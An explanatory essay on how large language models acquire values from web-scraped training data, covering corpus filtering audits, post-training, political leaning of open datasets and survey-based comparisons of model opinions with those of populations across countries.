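# Can AI systems trained on internet data be aligned with human values and democratic principles?

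## What the question asks, and how a model learns values from the web

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time. It has learned which piece is likely to come next from an enormous collection of human writing. These models run the chat assistants ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which people ask about marriages and sick parents as readily as about spreadsheets. AI alignment is the attempt to make such systems act as people want them to, or as they should. Most of what a language model has learned about people comes from the internet, where some people write a great deal and others write nothing. People also disagree about what good values for an assistant would be.

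Views on whether adult children must look after their parents differ widely between countries. The World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs, asks people how far they agree that "Adult children have the duty to provide long-term care for their parents". In China in 2018, 62% agreed strongly and another 36% agreed, out of 3,036 answers (World Values Survey, 2023). In the Netherlands in 2022, 12% agreed or agreed strongly and 54% disagreed (World Values Survey, 2024). In Germany in 2017–18, about 48% agreed and 36% disagreed (World Values Survey, 2023). These figures lack the weights that turn a sample into a national estimate, but no plausible weighting would close the gap between 98% in China and 12% in the Netherlands.

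Part of the gap corresponds to differences in what the state provides. *The moral assumption of care for parents* (Aristegui Fradua, Beloki Marañón and Silvestre Cabrera, 2023) compared 34 countries using a sister survey, the European Values Study. People in the Nordic countries and the Netherlands disagreed most with the same statement, while those in Belarus, Georgia, Albania and Russia agreed most. In a closer study of five countries, the type of welfare state had the strongest association with people's answers. A Norwegian who rejects the duty may care about old people as much as a Georgian does, but expect the municipality to send a nurse. A survey answer or a sentence on a web page therefore reflects both a person's values and their circumstances.

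### From web pages to an assistant's answer

Developers build a model in two broad stages. The first and by far the larger is pretraining, for which they collect a corpus of text, mostly from the web. They choose which pages to include using quality filters, which are rules or classifiers. The resulting mix of writers differs between corpora. The text about caring for parents, for example, might include posts from a carers' forum, a lawyer's page on maintenance claims, a commentary on Confucius and many advice columns.

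The model then works through the corpus, predicting each token (a word or a fragment of one) from those before it. Suppose that 1,000 passages open with "Grown children owe their parents", and that 700 continue with "care" and 300 with "nothing". For each passage, the training procedure calculates a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A model that gives "care" a probability of 0.9 and "nothing" 0.1 averages a penalty of 0.76. Giving "care" 0.7 and "nothing" 0.3 lowers the average to 0.61, the minimum possible. Real corpora seldom repeat a sentence so exactly, so the model has to generalise across similar ones, but training still pushes its probabilities towards the proportions in the text.

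Those are proportions of passages, not of people, so a blogger with 200 posts on the ingratitude of children counts as much as 200 people who each wrote once, while a woman who spent the same years nursing her mother and never posted is not counted at all.

Pretraining yields a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, so it has no single answer to the question about parents. The likely continuation of a Dutch newspaper column differs from that of a post on an Indian family forum. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares such models with market prices and government statistics, which also summarize a mass of human information and make it usable by losing much of it. A model's summary is less accurate the rarer something is in the training data, so it will probably be worst on customs that few web pages describe. The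 paper also counts election results as summaries of this kind. But a corpus, unlike an election, has no rule for weighting the opinions it compresses. Their weight depends on who happened to publish and what the filter kept.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) outlines the usual steps. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with answers they regard as good and train the model to make those answers more probable. If the example answer to "Must I support my parents?" begins by asking about the family's means and customs, and thousands of other examples take the same tone, the model picks up that tone.

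Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually follows. The model produces two answers, perhaps one that stresses gratitude and one that stresses the daughter's own life, and a human rater picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score any answer, though this method has its own statistical limits. The developer then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Increasingly, another AI system does part of the rating, guided by principles the company has written.

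At each of these steps, somebody decides what a good answer is. Chalkidis reviewed the public documents on six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. All six were meant to be helpful, harmless and truthful, but the documents often left unclear who had chosen those aims and rarely specified which should take priority when two conflict. For example, helpfulness can conflict with harmlessness when a man asks for help telling his mother that he is moving out, because the news may distress her.

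*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measured how post-training changes a model's position on contested topics such as immigration. The researchers started with base models of three to eight billion parameters, asked them 550 value-laden questions at intervals during training, sampled five answers to each, and had GPT-4o classify every answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. Fine-tuning changed the models' positions early and substantially. When the researchers trained one of the smaller models on WildChat, a collection of logged conversations between users and a chatbot, the average probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. When they trained the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of task instructions, the probability of a neutral answer barely changed and support for immigration rose by 0.15.

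Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training on a standard dataset did little after that, because the answers raters chose and the answers they rejected expressed nearly the same values. However, one of the three algorithms they tried still raised support for immigration by 0.18. Preference training did reshape the models' positions when the researchers used an artificial dataset whose paired answers differed sharply in values.

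In WildChat, real users wrote the prompts, but GPT-3.5 wrote the answers. It tended toward cautious neutrality, and Bhatia and colleagues think it likely that the new models learned this tendency from its answers. If so, one company's post-training choices passed into other models through a public dataset. The experiment has limits. The models are small, a language model classified the responses, and the design doesn't examine what the models had already learned in pretraining. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the classifications and agreed with 92% of them.

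No one has followed the question about parents through training in this way, but there is some evidence from trained models. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on ten personal dilemmas, including that of an eldest child who lives abroad. Across the ten, adding a sentence such as "I am from India" moved all three models' advice towards family and authority, according to two AI judges. The study also reports that the advice is more individualist than local opinion. That comparison is unsupported for the eldest child's dilemma, because it relies on item 31 of the World Values Survey, which the study labels "obedience". In the list of survey items in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024), item 31 is about whether men make better business executives than women, and the duty to parents is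 item 38. The effect of naming a country does not depend on the survey. It shows that the trained assistants have kept some of the base model's variety, and that a stated nationality affects which values they express.

### Platform data and its two routes

Much of the material comes from online platforms, whose design, ranking, moderation and terms of service shape who speaks and what is kept. This platform data consists of text and records of users' behaviour. It reaches AI systems by two routes.

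A post in a carers' group, such as "My brother left me to nurse our mother alone," may end up in a pretraining corpus if the platform lets crawlers in and the post survives moderation and filtering. Readers' clicks, likes and time on the page instead feed the recommender, the system that ranks what each user sees next. In chat assistants, a thumbs-up can become preference data for post-training. A click doesn't show why a reader opened the post. She may have felt sympathy or anger at the brother, or she may be his wife.

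The behavioural route can also affect the text route. If a ranking system favours furious posts about siblings, some people will write more furiously and others will leave. A crawler that arrives a year later will collect the resulting posts as ordinary text, with nothing on the page to show that the ranking system influenced them.

### What a model could be aligned with

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel divides the alignment problem into two parts. The technical part is how to build values into a system so that it reliably acts on them, and the normative part is which values to build in. Gabriel doubts that the two can be fully separated, with the technical part solved first and the values added later, because methods that maximise a reward suit some moral theories, especially utilitarianism, better than theories built on rights.

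He also denies that learning from data avoids the normative part. A developer who wants a system to pick up values from human conduct must still choose whose conduct to use, and whether to leave out the cruel and the fanatical. People can also be wrong. Nearly everyone in the Chinese sample affirms a duty to parents, which shows that the norm is popular there, but no quantity of survey answers or web pages will settle whether a particular daughter in Chengdu ought to give up her job. So if the question is whether internet data alone can align an AI system, the answer is no. It remains open whether other help can align a system that starts from such data.

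Gabriel lists six things a system might align with, and in practice they quickly lead to different actions. For example, a woman with a job in another city might tell her assistant to find the cheapest care home near her father.

| Target | What the assistant does | Where it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Finds the cheapest home, however grim | It takes her words literally |
| Intentions | Finds a decent home that she can afford | She may intend something unwise or unfair |
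| Revealed preferences | Notes that she puts off calls to her father, and picks a home that will ask little of her | Her habits may come from exhaustion |
| Ideal preferences | Works out what she would want if she were informed and reasoned well, and mentions a home-care grant | A well-informed person can still want something selfish |
| Interests | Protects her health, her income and her tie to her father | What is good for her may wrong him |
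| Values | Weighs what she, her brother and the state each owe him | People disagree about what anyone owes |

Revealed preferences matter most for systems that learn from platforms, because platforms record behaviour. Gabriel grants that the data exist, that economists know how to work with them, and that an assistant could use them without waiting for instructions. But he objects that people choose things that harm them, have preferences about how others should live, and adapt their preferences to what they can get. The last objection is strong in the case of caring for parents. A daughter whose family has always expected her to do the nursing may "choose" it every day, and the record of her behaviour will look like a preference.

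Correcting for ignorance and bad reasoning helps, but someone has to design the correction, and the system then no longer just observes. Gabriel favours principles that leave people room to direct themselves within moral limits. In the example, the person with the most at stake is the father, who is not the user. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) holds that an assistant must respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society, and that its principles should come out of fair deliberation in society.

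LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, objects that identifying a normative part of the problem does not establish how anyone should decide it. LaCroix prefers to ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs, and treats those as questions of governance. The objection is fair when applied to the distinction alone, but less so when applied to Gabriel's article, much of which is about fair ways to choose.

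### What democratic principles can require

Gabriel's discussion, which draws on the political philosopher John Rawls, supports four requirements that a phrase like "democratic principles" tends to run together.

One democratic principle is that people count equally. A corpus that weights pages rather than people violates it. Counting each of the world's adults equally would not easily fix this, because the near-unanimous answer of the Chinese sample would outweigh that of the Dutch, who have a working system of public care behind their answer.

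Another is that the people affected by the rules authorise them. A sensible rule can still lack legitimacy, the standing of a decision that people have good reason to accept even when they disagree with it. Gabriel argues that a vote can show that people have actively endorsed a principle, which is more than showing that the principle is justified. European laws on supporting parents have some of this legitimacy. *Attitudes Towards Filial Responsibility in 11 European Countries* (Kääriäinen, Tanskanen and Danielsbacka, 2024) reports that Scandinavian countries put no legal duty on adult children to support their parents financially, while almost all other European countries do. Danes and Germans can each vote for a parliament that would change their law, but they can't vote to change the advice that an American company's assistant gives them by default, even if the company publishes its principles.

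Democratic principles can also require respect for reasonable disagreement. Rawls held that people who reason in good faith will keep disagreeing about how to live, but can still agree on shared rules for different reasons. The German figures look like this kind of disagreement. An assistant that told every German to take in their parents would be imposing one side's view, but one that always stayed neutral would be little help to a woman who has to decide by Friday. Respect also does not extend to everything a society approves of, and Gabriel would keep constraints on AI where a popular practice is oppressive.

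Finally, a model's values must stay open to revision. Earlier generations accepted grave injustices as normal, and Gabriel infers that it would be a mistake to tie AI too closely to present morality. Norms about parents change within a generation. Kääriäinen and colleagues compared surveys from 2001 and 2017 and found that belief in the duty had weakened in ten of the eleven countries and strengthened only in Great Britain. A model that learned mainly from older text would give Hungarians or Finns a standard that many of them have dropped. LaCroix adds that revision requires institutions through which the affected communities can contest what a system does.

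A model trained on web text faces three difficulties in learning human values. First, the text over-represents people who publish, so it is uncertain whose values the model has learned. Second, post-training adds the choices of a small number of companies and raters. Third, people's behaviour is not enough to establish what they want. A woman who puts off calling her father may be indifferent, overworked or afraid of what she will hear, and a log of her behaviour would look the same in each case.

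The hardest values to identify are the ones people hope to acquire. Philosophers use "aspiration" to mean working to acquire a value that one does not yet fully hold or understand. A woman may wish she were a more patient daughter and be trying, so far with little success, to become one. Her past conduct is evidence against this wish, and if asked what she wanted, she might not yet be able to say.

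## What audits of training text show about who wrote it

Some developers publish their training text, and others describe their filters in enough detail for outsiders to rebuild them. Researchers have used both to study whose writing ends up in training data. The best-known audits date from 2021 to 2024 and cover corpora used to train models that companies have since replaced. Their figures are out of date, but newer corpora still use several of the same filters. Audits from 2025 and 2026 examine newer collections and their political content.

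A model can learn from the carer's post about her brother only if a crawler collects it and it passes a language filter, at least one quality filter and a program that removes duplicates. Each of these steps excludes some people's writing more often than other people's.

### The crawl and the language filter

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) audited C4, a corpus that Google researchers made from the April 2019 snapshot. They looked up where the servers behind 175,000 of its pages were located and found that 51.3% of the pages were on American servers. For every 10,000 pages on American servers, there were about 340 on servers in India, 10 in the Philippines, 6 in Pakistan and 3 in Nigeria, all countries with tens of millions of English speakers. A server's location is weak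 evidence of where an author lives. A blogger in Lagos may rent space on a server in Virginia, for example, so the imbalance between writers is probably smaller.

The largest single source in C4 was Google's patent site, ahead of Wikipedia and every newspaper. Organisations also wrote much of the rest of the web. For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites that have an "about" page and paired each with another page from the same site. Their classifier attributed 7.7 million of the sites to organisations and 2.6 million to individuals. A crawl may well hold more pages about the care of ageing parents by care-home companies and law firms than by people caring for their own parents.

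Developers of English corpora then discard pages that a program judges to be in another language. C4 kept only pages rated at least 99% likely to be in English. Lucy and colleagues ran four such programs on their websites, which had all already passed a looser English filter. One program was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with East Asia as a page associated with Northern Europe. The programs tended to misclassify the names of people, places and products as foreign text, and they gave low scores to pages that mix languages. Asian pages still scored lowest after the researchers controlled for topic and length. This step could remove a post by a carer in Manila who switches between English and Tagalog.

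The multilingual version of C4 covers 101 languages, but *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many of them have little text and that the text in smaller languages is much noisier than the English. Spam is a serious problem in Chinese corpora. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) cites users' reports that Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had inserted Chinese gambling and lottery phrases into its work. If those phrases came from the training text, as the paper suggests, advertisers influenced the model by publishing in bulk.

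### Reddit votes and quality filters

A quality filter needs some standard of good writing. For WebText, the training corpus for its 2019 model GPT-2, OpenAI used votes on the discussion site Reddit. It excluded Wikipedia and kept other web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three "karma", a score based on other users' votes.

Reddit's users therefore decided what entered WebText, since a carers' forum could get in only if one of them linked to it and others approved. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) cites figures from 2016 showing that 71% of those users were men, 59% were aged 18 to 29, and 43% were liberal, compared with 19% who were conservative. OpenAI never released WebText, so the researchers examined an open copy. One per cent of its 311,000 domains supplied 75% of its documents, and the BBC and the *Guardian* were the largest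 suppliers, at about 1.5% each. Much of the text that Reddit's users picked was written by professional journalists.

Reddit users' votes also affected the selection of pages that nobody on Reddit had linked to. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to tell WebText, Wikipedia and books apart from random Common Crawl pages, and used its scores to decide which other pages to keep. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this classifier from OpenAI's description and scored 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Articles from schools in richer, better-educated and more urban places scored higher, but each difference was small. Scores were one percentage point higher where local home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with degrees was 17 percentage points higher. Together, the school and neighbourhood characteristics accounted for 14% of the variation between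 schools.

Subject and style mattered far more. Among opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Writing in the first or second person lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9. If this pattern holds outside school newspapers, the carer's short, first-person post would score badly. Articles from unreliable news outlets scored as high as articles from reliable ones, so the classifier's scores did not indicate accuracy either.

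In *AboutMe*, too, a page's topic usually affected its quality score more than its region did. Lucy and colleagues calculated that a filter keeping only the 10% of pages most similar to those Reddit users link to would keep 43% of game developers' pages. A filter removing the 10% least similar would remove 31% of home inspectors' pages. A classifier that used Wikipedia as its standard removed 20% of the pages by people who describe themselves as "momma", twice the overall rate.

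A widely used set of rules that filters pages by length, repetition and symbols removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations', slightly reducing the dominance of organisations in the crawl. This surprised the researchers, who had expected organisations' pages to be kept more often because organisations have editors and budgets.

More recent filters use a language model to judge pages. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company Hugging Face built FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. The company had Meta's Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value at school level, trained a small classifier on the ratings, and kept every page the classifier scored 3 or more. That left 1.3 trillion tokens. A model trained on the smaller corpus scored 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions, while one trained on the full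 corpus scored 46%, which explains why developers like such filters.

The selection also favoured history, culture and teaching over entertainment, travel and business. Penedo and colleagues tested how well models trained on each corpus could predict other kinds of text. Models trained on the full corpus were generally better at predicting informal writing, including Reddit posts, tweets in African American English and posts from 4chan, a message board known for offensive content. Those trained on the educational corpus did better on Wikipedia and academic papers.

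The preference for encyclopedic prose can do more damage in a small language, where there is less text to lose. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) describes a corpus of Somali web pages scored by their overlap with a sample from Wikipedia. The paper acknowledges that this filter gives lower scores to news full of Somali names and that the corpus contains too little conversation. It reports no model trained on the corpus so far, so the filter's effect on a model's answers is unknown.

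### Word lists and duplicates

C4's makers also discarded every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine's suggestions clean. Dodge and colleagues sorted pages by dialect, using a model trained on tweets, and found that the list had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in what the model labels Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. In a sample of 100,000 removed pages, only about 31% fell into largely sexual groups, while other groups dealt with medicine, law or politics.

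Even so, the word list accounts for little of the rarity of African American English in C4. The dialect makes up 0.07% of the finished corpus, and by the audit's figures, restoring everything the list removed would raise that share only to about 0.11%. The rest of the shortage must have arisen earlier, either in what people publish on the open web or in the other filters, unless the model, which was trained on tweets, fails to recognise the dialect in longer writing.

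A newer audit suggests that which sentences get flagged depends heavily on the filter. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, compared four filters on English sentences that mention gender or regional origin. The word list used for C4 flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mention transgender people and 48.5% of those that mention cisgender people. It also flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mention Central Americans, whereas the toxicity classifier used for Dolma, a large open corpus, flagged 8.1% of them. The rates are so high because they exclude sentences that no filter flagged. They also concern the people a sentence mentions, who may not have written it.

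Stranisci and colleagues had two students read 500 of the sentences and decide which to remove. The students would have kept 88.5% of those a filter flagged. The researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the figure does not give the error rate for the whole web, but it suggests that the filters and human readers often apply different standards.

Deduplication affects how much a piece of writing counts in a training corpus. FineWeb's method, MinHash, reduces each page to 112 numbers calculated from its five-word sequences. If two pages have a fraction *s* of their combined sequences in common, each number matches with probability *s*. The program splits the numbers into 14 groups of 8 and treats the pages as duplicates if all 8 match in any group. The probability of this is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, which is 77% for pages that are 75% alike and 5% for pages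 that are 50% alike. The program keeps one page at random from each cluster of duplicates. If 300 people repost the same complaint about nursing fees, only one copy remains, so the corpus no longer shows that 300 people agreed with it.

Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots, starting from the newest. This deleted as much as 90% of the oldest snapshots. In one that they examined, the remaining text contained more advertisements and lists of keywords than the deleted text. They then removed duplicates within each snapshot separately, which gave better models. This method gives more weight to pages that stay online longer. A newspaper article that stays up for years can enter the corpus once per snapshot, while a post that vanished after a month because a carers' forum closed will probably enter once or not at all.

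### The political leaning of open corpora

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent attempt to measure opinion in training text. The team sampled between 145,000 and 474,000 documents from each of six datasets used to train three open models. Two language models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, labelled every document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

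| Dataset | Use | Left | Right | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining of OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Later pretraining of OLMo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Fine-tuning set | Supervised fine-tuning of OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference set | Preference training of OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

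All six contain more left-leaning than right-leaning text, but the measured gap depends on how accurate the labels are. Ceron and colleagues tested their labelling on 2,923 American news articles that people had already rated. The models recognised 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. Correcting for that difference alone would raise the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning text in Dolma 3 from 1.77 to about 2.25.

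A bigger worry is that the models label neutral pages as political. In the news test, they did this to 14% of neutral articles. They labelled about 94% of Dolma 3 neutral and 6% political. At the news test's error rate, false alarms alone would make up about 13% of the corpus, more than twice the share they labelled political. They evidently make fewer mistakes on recipes and product pages than on news, but the study does not show how many fewer. Its second test used documents from Dolma itself but included no neutral ones. If the models wrongly labelled just under 2% of neutral pages as left-leaning and none as right-leaning, those errors could account for the whole gap between left- and right-leaning pages in Dolma 3.

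Errors that lopsided are unlikely, because the reported accuracy figures imply that in the news test the models wrongly labeled roughly 140 articles left-leaning and 120 right-leaning. If errors in the corpus are split about as evenly, the real gap is larger than the measured one. The evidence therefore best supports a tilt to the left, but the method isn't precise enough to justify a ratio to two decimal places.

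Ceron and colleagues also counted documents from 94 news outlets, in what they call a classifier-free check. Left-leaning outlets supplied 84.6% of these documents in Dolma 3. The check adds little, however, because they counted only documents that the classifier had already labelled political, and 74 of the 94 outlets lean left. If every outlet had supplied the same number of documents, the left-leaning share would still have been 79%.

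The labels also reflect American politics. The instructions to the models equate left with Democratic views and right with Republican views, and list support for social programmes as a sign of the left. A Dutch article that takes public nursing care for granted might be labelled left-leaning, even if most Dutch conservatives would agree with it. An advice column that tells a daughter to put her own life first would probably be labelled neutral and excluded from the analysis, even though countries differ widely on the value it expresses.

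The two post-training sets contain a smaller share of political documents than the pretraining corpora, but those documents lean further left. This fits Bhatia and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning shifts a model's positions early. Some of the lean may come from teaching models to be polite, because common topics in the fine-tuning set's political documents include stereotypes, respect and harmful requests.

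The researchers then compared the data with the models' own positions. They took 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, such as one in favour of free childcare, and collected 2,160 answers to each from every model, varying the wording. Another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged whether documents supported or opposed eight broad policies, including a larger welfare state and tighter limits on migration. The researchers scored each dataset on each policy by subtracting the number of opposing documents from the number of supporting ones, then dividing by the total of the two. Across the eight policies, the correlation between a model's scores and its dataset's scores averaged 0.88.

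That average covers seven model-dataset pairs, five of which involve versions of OLMo 3. The correlation for Pythia and the Pile was 0.66, which is not statistically significant with only eight policies.

Even a very high correlation between a model's positions and its training corpus would not show that the model learned them there, because the corpora are so alike. The scores for RefinedWeb and the Pile correlate at 0.997. Falcon 2 trained on RefinedWeb, and its positions correlate with that corpus at 0.88, so they must also correlate with the Pile, on which it did not train, at between 0.84 and 0.91. Absorbing views from RefinedWeb could have produced these figures, but so could English web text in general or some later step common to many models. Ceron and colleagues describe the link as an association and do not claim a cause. To establish one, researchers would have to change the text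 and retrain the model.

The makers of the four pretraining corpora used different filters, yet the text in all four leans for or against the same policies, differing mainly in how strongly. Filters clearly affect which topics and dialects remain, but there is little sign here that the differences between filters reverse a corpus's political leaning. All four corpora are mainly English and all went through some filtering, so comparing them can't show what the unfiltered web would look like.

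### Closed corpora, licences and disclosure

None of these audits examined the text used to train today's ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Penedo and colleagues point out that developers often treat their choice of data as a trade secret. Even Meta, which let anyone download Llama 3, did not release its training text. OpenAI and Anthropic also run their own crawlers, so their data may differ from Common Crawl even before filtering.

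An outsider also needs to know how heavily the developer weighted each source, which counting the documents in a corpus would not reveal. OpenAI disclosed the weights for GPT-3. According to Dodge and colleagues, 22% of GPT-3's training mix came from an enlarged version of WebText and 3% from English Wikipedia, so pages chosen through Reddit votes had about seven times the weight of Wikipedia.

Licensing deals and blocking now also affect which text companies can train on. In 2024 Reddit agreed to license its users' posts to Google and OpenAI, and many website owners ask AI crawlers to stay away. A company with a licence can train on threads that a public crawl lacks, which makes open corpora a less reliable guide to closed ones. The platform's owner signs the contract, and the users who wrote the posts may never hear of it.

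A developer can instead use only text that anyone is free to reuse. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text, though its makers still remove non-English pages and apply a quality classifier, with a very low threshold, to the web portion. This approach respects authors' rights better, but it is likely to leave out much everyday writing about family life, because people rarely attach an open licence to a forum post about their mother. Lucy and colleagues acknowledge that authors may want their text left out. Respecting those wishes can make a corpus less representative.

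The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of the content they trained on. The summary can help outsiders learn whether a company used a particular platform. Researchers would need the text itself, including what the company threw away, to find out whose posts the filters dropped.

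## What questionnaires and logged conversations show about the values models express

Post-training can change what a model learned from its training data, so researchers also test finished models. Most of their studies ask a model survey questions and compare its answers with people's. A few look at what assistants tell users in ordinary conversations.

### Scoring a model against a population

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built a dataset called OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They showed a model each question with its lettered answers and recorded the probability it gave to each letter as the next token. They excluded the option of refusing to answer and rescaled the other probabilities to add up to 100%. This let them compare the model's distribution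 of answers with that of the American public, or of any of 60 groups, such as Democrats or people over 65.

The researchers compared two spreads of answers using the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement of answers needed to turn one spread into the other. Moving 10% of the answers by one option adds 0.1 to the distance, and moving them by two options adds 0.2. With *N* options in order, the distance *W* can be at most *N* − 1, so the score for a question is 1 − *W*/(*N* − 1). They averaged this score over all the questions.

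Suppose a poll asks whether adult children must care for their parents, and 40% of a group strongly agree, 30% agree, 20% disagree and 10% strongly disagree. A model gives the same options 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The running totals differ by 0.3 after the first option (40% and 10%), 0.4 after the second (70% and 30%) and 0.3 after the third (90% and 60%). The distance is the sum of these gaps, 1.0, so the score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67, even though the model's opinions are the reverse of the group's.

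Other imaginary models, scored against the same group, show what the measure rewards:

| Model's answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| 0%, 0%, 0%, 100% | 2.0 | 0.33 |

A model that always gives the group's most common answer scores no better than one that reverses the group's split of answers, and a model that divides its answers evenly among the options scores higher than both. A score of 0.8 therefore means little without knowing how the model's answers were distributed and what other groups of people score.

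### What OpinionQA found

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs, all long since replaced. Each of the 60 demographic groups was closer in its opinions to the American public as a whole than any of the models. Most of the models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

Post-training reversed some of the differences between groups. OpenAI's base model davinci was closer to people earning under $30,000 a year (0.801) than to those earning over $100,000 (0.777). The later model text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, was closer to the higher earners (0.708) than to the lower earners (0.692). The base model was about equally close to very conservative and very liberal Americans (0.772 and 0.768), while the later model was closer to the very liberal (0.711) than to the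 very conservative (0.661).

These shifts are smaller than the fall in the later model's scores with every group. That fall came largely from the model's certainty, as it typically gave more than 99% of its probability to a single answer. For example, its approval of Joe Biden was above 99%, although many Democrats had doubts about him. On contentious topics, its answers resembled the most common views of liberals and moderates, without the disagreement within those groups. As the table shows, such certainty greatly lowers a model's score even when it picks the most popular answer.

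The small base model ada scored highest with every income and ideological group, perhaps because it did the opposite and spread its probability almost evenly across the answers to every question. That would also explain why ada did not move closer to a group when the researchers told it to answer as one of the group's members, although most of the models moved somewhat closer.

All nine models' answers poorly matched the views of people over 65, the widowed and those who often attend religious services. OpenAI's published account of an earlier RLHF model lists almost no raters over 65. Older people, who have the most at stake in questions about old age, may therefore have been scarce among the raters as well as on the web.

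### Comparisons between countries

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the method beyond the United States. Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. The paper scores similarity as one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares the two distributions of answers option by option and ignores the order of the options. A model that picks "agree" when every respondent picks "strongly agree" therefore scores as low as one that picks "strongly disagree".

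The team tested one model, built by their employer, Anthropic. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The model was also far more certain than people are. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, it gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. In the surveys, 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it.

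Even when asked the questions in Russian, the model gave answers closer to those of Americans and Canadians than to those of Russians. Asking it how someone from Russia would respond moved its answers towards Russian opinion overall, but sometimes much too far. For example, about 31% of Russians call sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8% by default and 73.9% when told to answer as a Russian.

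Psychological tests gave similar results. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared language models with people from many countries. On cognitive tasks, the models most resembled people from WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) societies, and the resemblance weakened with distance from those societies (a correlation of −0.70). The models' answers to psychological questionnaires were still an outlier among the human populations, so a model can be closer to Americans than to Ethiopians without being very close to Americans.

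The updated version of *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) compared answers from five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with World Values Survey data. All five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling GPT-4 and its successors to answer as a person from a given country improved the match for 71–81% of countries and territories.

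In *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent*, Johnson, Panai and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 to summarize laws, speeches and philosophical texts from several countries rather than answer a questionnaire. They read three to five outputs per test to see whether the values had changed. GPT-3 turned a section of Australia's firearms law into a warning about lost liberties, and a speech in which Angela Merkel defended admitting refugees into an argument for limiting immigration. The summaries of a UNESCO text on AI and climate change preserved its values well.

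The link between GPT-3's summaries and American opinion is weak in places. Johnson and colleagues support the Merkel example partly with a survey in which 32% of Americans said that immigration increases unemployment, a minority view there too. GPT-3 also summarised a French passage by Simone de Beauvoir as a call to rape and garbled the history of Lithuania. These errors seem to reflect poor comprehension more than American values, since English made up 93% of the model's training text. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), which revisits the study, explains the accent as the model's "normative centre of gravity". A handful of summaries can illustrate such a centre but are too few to establish where it lies.

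### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers often test old models. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, for example, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3, BLOOM and Qwen. Besides making the usual comparison with the World Values Survey, they checked the models' answers against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and three regional charters. This is useful because a model could match a population perfectly on a question where most people in it would deny somebody's rights.

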